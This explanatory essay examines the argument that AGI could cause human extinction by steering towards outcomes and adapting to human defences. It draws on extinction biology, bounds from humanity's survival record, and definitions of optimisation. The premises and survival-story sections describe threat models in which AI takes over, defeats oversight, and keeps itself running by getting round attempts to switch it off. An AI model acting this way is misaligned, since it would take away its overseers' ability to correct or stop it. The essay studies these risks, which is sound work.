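# Why the extinction risk from AGI is argued to be a matter of outcomes rather than environmental change

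## The claim and the terms it uses

The argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause human extinction depends on a distinction between dangers that adapt to people's defences and dangers that don't. A warming climate follows the physics of the atmosphere and does not respond when people move north, so a family that finds cooler ground is safe from the heat until that ground warms too. A chess program recalculates after every move its opponent makes. If the opponent shelters the king, the program attacks from another side, so a defence that held on move ten may be worthless by move fifteen.

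Species usually die out because their environment changes or competitors displace them. Humans have so far survived such pressures by moving, inventing and adapting. The claim is that this record gives little reason to expect humans to survive AGI, because a system more capable than people could steer the world towards an outcome without them and adjust to counter whatever they did in response.

An outcome here is a state of the world, or a set of states, that a process tends to bring about. Steering means bringing about a particular outcome from many starting points by correcting for obstacles. Dangers that don't steer, such as asteroids and droughts, are undirected hazards. The distinction concerns how a danger behaves when people respond to it, not its size. A large enough asteroid would kill everyone without changing course in response to where people sheltered.

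### Terms

AGI means an AI system that can do almost any mental task a capable human can. Some writers use a stricter definition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires an AGI to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. A superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including science and strategy.

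The argument depends on AI systems being able to defeat humanity, and less on whether they count as AGI or superintelligence. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, hold that AI could threaten human existence without meeting the conditions for either. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe one way this might happen, in which millions of systems, each with roughly human ability, together run large parts of the economy and the weapons.

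A system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended, in ways that matter to people. The term does not imply malice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a badly specified objective can produce catastrophic behaviour even in a system that has no attitude towards humans.

Human extinction is the death of every human being, a much stronger condition than most talk of catastrophe suggests. A disaster that killed nine people in ten would leave about 800 million alive, more than lived on Earth for most of history. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from two other endpoints. In irreversible collapse, people may live on but have permanently lost the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may even be healthy and prosperous, but they have no lasting influence over where civilisation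 goes. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the future that humans cannot take back, belongs with permanent disempowerment because it may or may not kill anyone.

Writers on "existential risk" often fail to distinguish these endpoints. Cappelen and colleagues use the phrase for extinction, for a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and for a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude only the case in which AI systems hold political control and people still run their private lives. As they point out, a stricter definition of doom has a lower probability, so an estimate of existential risk under their definition overstates the risk of extinction by an unknown amount. The burden of proof also depends on the endpoint. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention,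 dispersal, adaptation and recovery would all fail, and an explanation of how the disaster starts does not show this.

### The argument in five premises

Versions of the standard case differ in wording and in how finely they cut the steps. Most of them reduce to the following.

1. People will build AI systems more capable than humans.
2. Those systems will steer towards outcomes.
3. Those outcomes will not include human survival.
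4. The systems will be able to prevail over human resistance.
5. Nothing will lead the systems to spare humans.

If all five premises hold, everyone dies. Premises 2 and 4 distinguish AGI from a warming climate. A thermostat satisfies premise 2 in a small way, since it brings a room back to the same temperature whether someone opens a window or lights a fire. But anyone can switch off a thermostat, whereas under premise 4 nobody can switch off the AGI.

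Premise 3 concerns what the outcome contains, and it covers two cases that are easy to confuse: the system might kill people as a means to its goal, or their deaths might be a side effect of something else it was doing. Premise 5 does not follow from premise 3, but it often goes unstated, perhaps because it seems to follow. A system could pursue an outcome in which humans play no part and still leave them alone, because killing them would hinder its goal more than help it, because they were useful, or because its goals gave some small weight to their survival. A reader can therefore accept the first four premises without accepting the fifth.

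Cappelen and colleagues compress the argument into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. For humanity to survive, at least one premise must fail, and they find four main ways this could happen, which they call survival stories. In a "technical plateau", scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough, and in a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. Premise 1 fails in both cases. In "alignment", the powerful systems arrive but their goals keep them from destroying humanity, so premise 3 or premise 5 fails. In "oversight", people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying them, so premise 4 fails.

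The four stories work like layers of protection, and humanity needs only one of them to hold. Let t, c, a and o be the chances that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. The chance of destruction is then

(1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o).

If every chance is 50%, the product is 6.25%. At 90% it is one in ten thousand, and at 10% it is about 66%. These figures show that people who differ moderately at each step will differ enormously in the final result, but we can't tell from them who is right, because nobody has measured the inputs.

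Cappelen and colleagues also favor this framing because it makes the optimist explain how humanity survives. They then raise a difficulty for each route to survival. AI keeps attracting money and talent, a ban would need the whole world to agree against the interest of each party, scarce resources and human attempts at control would bring AI systems into conflict with people, and oversight of ever more powerful systems would need ever more reliable safeguards. These difficulties are real, but the burden of proof shifts because of the framing as much as the facts. Written as five premises that must all be true, the same argument puts the burden on the pessimist, and someone who gave each premise 80%, assuming the ones before it, would put the probability that all five are true at about 33%.

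In a reply in the same journal, one critic objected that the paper never shows that very powerful systems would come into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen and colleagues answered their critics by doubting that people could deter systems vastly more powerful than themselves, and by pointing out that their time frame is thousands of years. The long time frame supports their conclusion, but over that span almost any persistent danger becomes serious, as they say themselves of conflict between nation-states.

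The discussion below assumes premise 1. AI coding agents already do a crucial part of engineering new AI systems, as Rendall and colleagues reported in October 2026. Many experts now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived.

### Where the argument came from

The main pieces of the argument appeared separately between 1960 and 2008. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener disputed the belief that a machine can do only what its makers put into it. Checkers programs already learned from past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat the people who had written them. Tricks that had worked against them early on might stop working. This led Wiener to warn that machines act so much faster than people that human correction may come too late. He also warned that a machine that has learned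 nuclear strategy from war games may win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival, if the rules of the game do not match what the country wants.

Both warnings survive in the modern argument, but Wiener's comparison doesn't include a machine that resists being stopped. He likens the operator to the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and would drown while searching his master's books for the spell to stop it. The apprentice fails because he is slow and knows too little, not because the broom keeps him from the books.

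Five years later the statistician I. J. Good gave premise 1 its best-known support by arguing for something very like it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Quotations often omit the rest of that sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

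In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping their original goals unaltered and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. Later writers call them instrumental goals. On this account, a system would have reason to get around a person trying to switch it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas into a single argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) describes the book as an influential exploration of how AI could become an existential threat.

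In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, three of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it. Their signatures show that leading AI researchers shared the worry, but are weaker evidence for the five premises. The statement doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, and a signatory might have been thinking of terrorists with an AI-designed pathogen.

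Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Earlier that year, their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted *The Problem*, a shorter and independently written version that comes closest to stating the case in terms of outcomes. *The Problem* defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, which does not require human-like desires. It contends that most of the states of the world a superintelligence might try to produce would be incompatible with human life.

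None of these authors presents the contrast between outcomes and environmental change as a named thesis, but it recurs throughout the literature, and other writers express it in their own words. Holden Karnofsky's essay *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity*, for example, discusses AI systems as "aiming" toward certain states of the world, partly because talk of goals and plans easily makes a machine sound like a person. The contrast is not always clear. MIRI describes one route to extinction in which industry expands so fast that its waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable, which would be a change of climate for the people living through it.

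### How common the argument is

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) provides some evidence on this. It uses language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview programme popular with AI researchers and executives. The study was first posted in December 2025, and an enlarged version covers 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. That version contains 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 are pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

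The models then grouped arguments that relied on the same causal story. The leading pessimistic story appears in 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers and closely resembles the argument above. AI systems become vastly more capable, pursue goals at odds with human welfare, and develop instrumental goals such as self-preservation. Most possible sets of goals have no place for humans, so a capable enough system displaces humanity, "causing extinction or catastrophic harm". This chain omits Premise 5, and its last phrase does not separate extinction from lesser catastrophes.

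The standard case accounts for 14 of the 106 chains, or about one in eight. It is prominent among pessimists, but most of them don't make it, at least on this programme. Others worry that technology in general is advancing faster than humans can oversee it (11 chains), or that a few governments or companies will use AI to control everyone else (7). The guests are not a random sample of experts, and the counts depend on how the models separated one story from another.

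The optimists reject different premises. Ten speakers see no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Five argue that AI lacks the drives that would make it a threat, because it is designed whereas humans evolved. Four trust oversight and shutdown, and three expect advanced AI to leave humans alone out of curiosity or indifference. The disagreement is more about causes and forecasts than about values. Truong and colleagues traced opposing conclusions back to the point where the reasoning first diverged, and found that 40.1% of the splits concerned cause and effect, 25.7% concerned forecasts, and 11.1% concerned judgements of good and bad.

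Their worked example contrasts Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks the danger is overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about, among other things, whether humanity's long history of finding countermeasures is any guide to a risk that allows no second attempt.

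## How species go extinct and how they survive change

Whether humanity's record of finding countermeasures is a guide to AGI depends partly on which dangers people have faced. Other species faced most of the same dangers, and more than 99% of all species that have ever existed are now extinct. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) divides the ordinary causes of extinction into gradual ones (environmental shifts, competition between species and evolutionary arms races) and abrupt ones, such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions.

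### Ordinary extinction

When a forest slowly dries into grassland, an animal that eats leaves has less food each century. Competition can also drive a species extinct, even in a climate that suits it. If two kinds of rodent eat the same seeds and one gathers them slightly faster, the slower one may die out. The two causes also combine. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) describes how a species can fail to adapt to a changing habitat because a competitor already suited to the new conditions moves in first.

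In an evolutionary arms race, the danger changes in response to defences. If gazelles evolve to run faster, the slowest cheetahs starve, and later cheetahs are faster too. This is the closest thing in ordinary extinction to the chess program that recalculates after every move, but the resemblance is weak. Cheetahs improve only over many generations, and when gazelles become scarce, cheetahs starve as well, which gives the remaining gazelles some relief.

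Global catastrophes are much rarer. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count five major and 13 lesser mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

A species can also vanish from the fossil record without dying out. Palaeontologists name fossils by their form, so if a population changes enough over half a million years, its later members get a new name even though the lineage never ended. Biologists call this pseudoextinction. In true extinction, the last members die and leave no descendants, and human extinction would be of this kind. The two are easy to confuse because adaptation can itself produce a new species, as Bürger and Krall (2004) point out in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*. A population may survive a changing climate by evolving into a different species.

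### Moving, adjusting and evolving

*Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Chevin, Lande and Mace, 2010) describes three ways a population can survive when its surroundings change. It can move to a place that still has the old conditions, its members can adjust their bodies or behaviour within their own lifetimes, or it can evolve. Farmland and cities now keep many species from moving. Any population with heritable variation can evolve, but there is a limit to how fast it can do so.

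Michael Lynch and Russell Lande published the simplest model of that limit in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch developed it further in 1995. Suppose the trait that matters is the date on which a bird lays its eggs. The best date is the one that brings the chicks out when caterpillars are most plentiful, and a warming climate moves this optimum earlier by an amount k every generation. Three other quantities decide what happens:

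- V_G is the heritable part of the variation in laying dates.
- V_S is the width of the fitness curve. When it is large, a bird can miss the best date by a lot and still raise chicks.
- r is the population's growth rate per generation when its average laying date is exactly right.

Selection pulls the average towards the optimum, and it pulls harder the further the average has fallen behind. If the average trails by a distance L, it moves each generation by about

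V_G · L / V_S.

At first the lag is small, so the birds evolve slowly and fall further behind. The lag grows until evolution matches the speed of the optimum. At that point V_G · L / V_S = k, which means

L = k · V_S / V_G.

Lagging behind costs chicks. It lowers the growth rate by L² / (2V_S), and putting in the steady lag gives a growth rate of

r − k² · V_S / (2V_G²).

The population persists only if this is above zero, so the optimum must move more slowly than

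V_G · √(2r / V_S).

Bürger and Krall give the same expression, with the logarithm of the number of offspring per individual in place of r, and credit it to the 1993 and 1995 papers. The expression is an approximation that works when V_G is small compared with V_S, and it leaves out the small loss of fitness from birds varying around their own average.

Bürger and Krall use two offspring per individual, so that r is about 0.69, and a V_S of 10. With a V_G of 0.25, the fastest rate of change the population can sustain is 0.093 units per generation, or about 8% of one standard deviation of the trait. If the optimum moves by 0.05 units per generation, the lag settles at 2 units and about 82% of the offspring survive. Each individual then leaves 1.64 survivors, so the population is safe. If the optimum moves twice as fast, the lag approaches 4 units and survival falls to 45%. Each individual then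 leaves 0.9 survivors, so the population shrinks by a tenth every generation.

Kopp and Matuszewski stress that a population in this position has no chance to catch up, because the optimum never stops moving. Even the best-adapted individuals do badly. A population has a better chance of catching up after a single sudden change. It shrinks at first, but the new optimum stays put, so evolution may reach it in time if the change was not too large and the population was large to begin with.

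In this model, the speed k is fixed and does not depend on what the population does. Birds that lay earlier do not make the spring come earlier, so a population that can evolve slightly faster than k is safe as long as k stays the same. If k rose every time the birds began to keep up, no fixed amount of heritable variation could guarantee their survival.

### How fast real populations can change

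Kopp and Matuszewski doubt that genetic evolution often changes a trait by more than 10% of a standard deviation per generation for more than a few generations. Faster change happens, but with heavy losses. During one drought, the average beak size in a population of Darwin's finches increased by 0.66 standard deviations, and 85% of the birds died.

The newest estimate of the rate of change that species can sustain is lower still. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, simulated about 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, using traits and mutation rates typical of wild species. Half of the populations were extinct within about 141 generations, and only 5% lasted for all 240,000 generations of the simulation. That 5% depends on how fast the researchers let the environment change, so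 the rate the survivors sustained is more useful. It was about 3% of a standard deviation per generation, or about 2% after correcting for the survivors' unusually rich supply of new mutations. Pagel and colleagues conclude that most species can sustain 2–4% at best.

They compared this with 25 bird populations that now breed or migrate earlier in the year. If those birds have generations of two to four years, they are changing by roughly 4–9% of a standard deviation per generation, which would be too fast to sustain. The comparison assumes the change is genetic, but some or all of it may be behavioural.

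In *Relating Rates of Global Change, Evolutionary Adaptation, and Extinction*, Rothman and Petrovskii assumed that species die out when they adapt too slowly to environmental change. From this they derived an S-shaped curve linking the extinction rate to the speed of that change. Extinction rates in the fossil record follow the curve when the speed is measured by changes in the global carbon cycle.

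In *Failure of the fittest*, Hall, Forien and colleagues (2026) found that the classic formula overestimates how well asexual species survive environmental change. All later members of an asexual population descend from its fittest individuals. When the environment changes quickly, the population loses the individuals with the best trait and collapses sooner than the formula predicts. In their simulations of sexual populations, the theory matched the outcomes.

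Adjustment within a lifetime, called phenotypic plasticity, can greatly raise the rate of change a population can survive. Chevin and colleagues added it to the model. Suppose that each degree of warming makes the best laying date ten days earlier, and that individual birds respond by laying nine days earlier. Genetic change then has to account for only the remaining day, and the population can tolerate warming ten times as fast, provided the flexibility does not harm the birds in other ways. Pagel and colleagues cite a model of great tits in which the birds could survive warming of 0.028°C a year without plasticity and nearly 0.5°C a year with it, compared with current global warming of about 0.02°C a year. Pagel and colleagues are wary of the higher figure because it assumes that the birds would keep responding in the same way under extreme conditions.

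### Why humans are hard to eliminate

If humans could adapt only through their genes, they would be a vulnerable species. A trait that shifts by 3% of a standard deviation per generation takes about 33 generations to move by one standard deviation, which for humans is more than 800 years. Chevin and colleagues expect species with long generations to be at greater risk for this reason.

Humans get around the limit by learning. People settled the Arctic without evolving fur because they could sew fur clothing. Someone who works out how to dig a deeper well can teach the neighbours in the same dry season. Technology also changes the conditions people live in, as when heating keeps a house at a steady temperature through winter. Culture therefore does much the same job as plasticity in the great tit model, but it also accumulates, because each generation starts with the techniques of the one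 before.

People also live almost everywhere. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) write in *Extinction of the human species* that, to cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a very wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that a large population and a varied diet tend to lower a species' risk of extinction, although large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with a higher risk.

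A large population protects a species from bad luck better than from rapid environmental change. Bürger and Krall warn that even a large population may not survive for long if the optimum for a trait moves by 10% of a standard deviation or more each generation. Learning also has limits, because it takes time and is most useful when this year's solution still works next year. Fur clothing, for example, kept working over many generations because Arctic winters stayed cold.

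### What 200,000 years of survival implies

Nobody can measure the natural risk of human extinction directly, since it has never happened. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues work backwards from the fact that humans are still here. They assume that the risk from natural causes is the same every year and call it μ. The chance of surviving for t years is then

e^(−μt).

*Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old. If the annual risk of extinction had been 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving this long would have been e^(−20), or about one in 500 million, so the risk was almost certainly lower. The upper limit on the risk depends on how small a chance of survival one is willing to accept. A chance of one in a million gives a limit of 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year, and a chance of one in ten gives 2.3/200,000, or 1 in 87,000. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, is about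 2 million years old, and a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long gives a limit of 1 in 870,000.

| Period survived | Chance of surviving it if the risk were at the bound | Bound per year | Bound per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in 140 (0.7%) |
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | about 1 in 870 (0.11%) |
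| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | about 1 in 8,700 (0.011%) |

These figures are upper bounds, and the true risk could be far below all of them. The tightest is based on the survival of the genus *Homo* over those 2 million years. Several *Homo* species died out in that time, some of them probably because of our own ancestors, but the genus survived because at least one line of descent did. The calculation counts a change from one species into the next as survival. That is reasonable if the question is whether anyone was left, but it means the figure bounds the risk for a lineage, not for a single species.

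Survivorship bias could distort these bounds on the extinction rate, because only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can ask how long it has lasted. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how large the distortion could be. They assumed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or writing, before they could study their own past, and that this step happened by chance. Even when the step was extremely unlikely in any given year, the bounds rose by less than a factor of two. If the yearly risk of extinction were high, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early in their history, so the long human history before science is evidence against a high risk.

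This reasoning fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop, say 195,000 years. Every species able to ask about its extinction risk would then have survived at least that long, so a 200,000-year record of survival would be almost no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, because it requires near-certainty that no human group could have developed much faster. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that the pace of development varied, though it doesn't show that science could have developed much sooner.

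Better evidence comes from species whose extinction would not have prevented people from being here to study the risk. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year for each species. That is far below the two bounds for *Homo sapiens*, though slightly above the bound for the genus *Homo*. The median human-like species lasted about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record.

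ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a different objection from Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes. Early humans did not depend on power grids or worldwide food trade, so a natural disaster that they could have survived might do more damage to a civilisation that does. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept part of this. For example, a country might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local. But they point out that for a natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by 870 if the tightest bound is right. Fragile supply chains are also a stronger reason to expect collapse than extinction, since people who never relied on them could survive their failure.

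Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' main caveat is that their bounds cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, which excludes nuclear war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one such war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the loosest bound. The researchers also say their figures give no reason to dismiss the risks from future technologies, including artificial general intelligence.

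AGI falls outside the bounds of the survival record because it is new, and it would do so even if it could not steer towards an outcome. Human-caused climate change also falls outside them, though it is no more directed than a drought. We therefore cannot tell from the survival record whether a danger that responds to people's defences is worse than one that doesn't.

### Asteroids, volcanoes, climate and disease

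ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins reviewed individual threats and judged the extinction risk from those unrelated to human activity to be extremely low. The leading explanation for the extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago is an asteroid about ten kilometres across. Another that size could cause human extinction, although some researchers think that groups of people would survive. Astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and the chance that one that wide will hit the Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000. Most of those would be far smaller than the one that killed the dinosaurs.

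Volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could cause human extinction. Newer evidence makes it unlikely that the eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago nearly wiped out humanity, although some scientists used to believe it did. Flood basalts, immense outpourings of lava that last for hundreds of thousands of years, are a more serious possibility. They occur once every 20 to 30 million years and probably played a significant part in three of the five major mass extinctions.

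The extinction risk from climate change is more disputed. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill conclude that the direct risk is very low. Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored", and that a hotter world could make other disasters more likely or harder to survive. In one model, a type of cloud that cools the planet breaks up at about 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly three times today's level, which causes another 8°C of warming. The modelers call this result highly uncertain.

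Natural pandemics are very unlikely to cause extinction on their own, and the review found no credible account of how one could. The disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas, about the worst toll in the historical record, but some people still survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it more plausible that disease would contribute to extinction alongside other disasters, but they think total extinction would be very hard to bring about even with several catastrophes at once.

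## What it means to steer the world towards an outcome

The second premise of the standard case is that AGI, unlike asteroids and eruptions, would steer towards outcomes. Several writers have tried to define steering without assuming that a machine has wishes or feelings.

### Many starting points, few end points

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. Flint calls the starting range the basin of attraction.

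One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess x, such as 1, and repeatedly replaces it with

x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2).

Each step lowers the guess if it is too high and raises it if it is too low. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next step gives 2.916, and later steps bring it back down to 1.41421. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after that kind of interference. But the basin has an edge, because from a guess of −1 the same program settles at −1.41421.

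A satellite fails Flint's test because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. A bottle cap also fails, since it keeps water in the bottle but doesn't return a drop that has escaped.

Systems that pass the test differ in how much disturbance they can withstand, which Flint calls robustness. A ball placed anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom, even if someone knocks it sideways, but a low fence will stop it. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A capable robot lifts the ball over the fence, so the ball reaches the bottom despite many more obstacles.

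The robot also adds new weaknesses. Cutting one wire might disable it, and changing a few bits of its memory might make it carry the ball to the top of the hill instead. Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny physical change can give it a new target and leave it just as effective, which is true of the robot but not of the ball on its own.

### How unlikely the result is

Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a way to put a number on steering, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank every possible outcome by how well it satisfies the goal, and let p be the share of outcomes at least as good as the one the system achieved. Its optimisation power in bits is

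log₂(1/p).

Each extra bit means that chance alone would produce a result at least that good half as often. A one-in-a-million result is worth 19.9 bits. Suppose someone has put eight books in alphabetical order. Only one of the 40,320 possible arrangements is alphabetical, so the result is worth 15.3 bits. If the goal was only to have the right book at the left-hand end, one arrangement in eight would meet it, and the same shelf is worth 3 bits.

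The number therefore depends on the goal and on what counts as a random try. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects that the definition leaves the latter unclear. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution, which can represent what one would expect if the system did nothing.

The amount of optimisation needed for human extinction depends heavily on the baseline. Almost every possible arrangement of the Earth's atoms contains no people, so a world without humans takes practically no optimisation when compared with all arrangements. Relative to natural events, however, extinction within a given century would take at least 7 bits, because even the loosest bound from humanity's survival record puts the chance at no more than about 1 in 140.

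Commenters on Yudkowsky's post raised two further problems. The measure doesn't account for how many attempts a system needed, and wealth or power can also produce results that would be unlikely by chance. A high score therefore doesn't prove intelligence. This matters little to the extinction argument, which depends on AI systems achieving their goals by whatever means.

### Whether the system would act differently

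An accident can also score highly, as when a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) excludes such cases with a causal test. It defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The rock fails this test because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost.

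Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse on a row of three icy squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can set off left or right, but one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time if it sets off to the right and 30% of the time if it sets off to the left, so it should set off to the right. If the experimenters then change the ice so that the mouse slips three times in four, a mouse that has learned this from repeated trials will set off to the left, because it is now more likely to end up on the right that way. This change in behaviour is evidence that the mouse was steering towards the cheese.

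The same test separates results that a system aims at from results that it merely causes. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a system that recommends online content by maximising predicted rather than actual clicks. Tom Everitt, one of the co-authors, had earlier proposed this design with other colleagues, and they judged it safe because it seemed to give the system no incentive to change people's opinions. But if the click predictions come from past user data, a change in how content affects opinions would change what the system recommends. By the causal test, the system is then influencing opinions in a directed way, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

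### Foreseeing the end without the steps

It is often easier to predict where a steering system will end up than what it will do next. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to predict either man's next move, and his best guess would be the same for both. Yet he can predict that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. Similarly, a passenger being driven through a strange city by a friend may not know where the drive began or which way the friend will turn next, and still be confident of reaching the airport.

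A forecaster usually has to work forward from the present to predict a process that doesn't steer. Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts, in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), calculates how quickly such a prediction can fail. A ball bounces between three round discs of radius R, a distance L apart. A small error in the ball's position changes the angle at which it bounces off a disc's curved edge, so the error grows by a factor of at least 2L/R by the next disc. For discs 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart, the factor is 5. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one.

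On a real, sloping pinball table, one can still predict that an unattended ball will end up in the drain, because every path runs downhill. But a lump of chewing gum in the right place would stop the ball for good.

Yudkowsky and Soares build their book on a distinction between hard calls and easy calls. Lincoln Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of their examples: any particular lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, though nobody can say which numbers will be drawn, and an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can track its molecules. *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, lists what the book treats as hard calls: when superintelligence will arrive, what method will produce it and what steps it would take to kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an easy call that superintelligence would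 defeat humanity.

*Resources for Part II*, the online notes to the book, explains that an outcome can be more predictable than the pathway "because many paths lead to the same destination". Any single story about how the outcome comes about is improbable. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only an 11% chance of happening exactly as told. That one such story is far-fetched is therefore a weak objection to the conclusion, but a vivid story is also weak support for it.

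These examples mix two reasons why an outcome can be easy to predict. An ice cube melts because almost every arrangement of its molecules at that temperature is liquid. Nothing steers it towards melting, and a freezer would keep it solid. People lose to the chess program Stockfish because it finds a way to checkmate them despite their resistance. The extinction argument relies on both reasons. An AGI is supposed to succeed in the way Stockfish does, but the absence of humans from the result is supposed to be more like the melting of the ice, because most goals an AGI might have would leave no place for people. That claim about goals needs a separate defence, because skill at reaching a target does not determine what the target is.

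Easy calls can also be wrong. Quirk searched the book for the phrase and found that one use concerns Vesna Vulović, who survived a plane crash in 1972. Anyone would have predicted her death, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention her survival as a reason for hope.

### A fixed aim and flexible means

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another online supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, uses Stockfish as an example of steering in a narrow domain. Stockfish always aims for checkmate, but it adapts its moves to its opponent's and will even give up its queen if that leads to mate. A river, by contrast, can't flow over a ridge to reach a lower valley on the far side.

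The gap in skill is large. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, an essay in the newsletter Understanding AI, gives Stockfish a rating of 3545 and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, 2839. In the Elo system that chess uses, a player rated d points below an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. For a gap of 706, that is 0.017, or fewer than two points in 100 games. The figure is rough, because programs and people earn their ratings against different opponents.

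### What steering does to adaptation

Building a sea wall doesn't make the sea rise faster. If the wall is high enough for the next century's water level, it protects a coastal town for a century. Human adaptation has mostly worked this way, against dangers that stay much the same while people learn.

A steering system corrects for a response as it would for any other disturbance, just as Flint's robot corrects for the fence. The response may still work, but only until the system finds a way around it. Copying the response widely may even make matters worse, because a system that has found a way past one copy can get past all of them.

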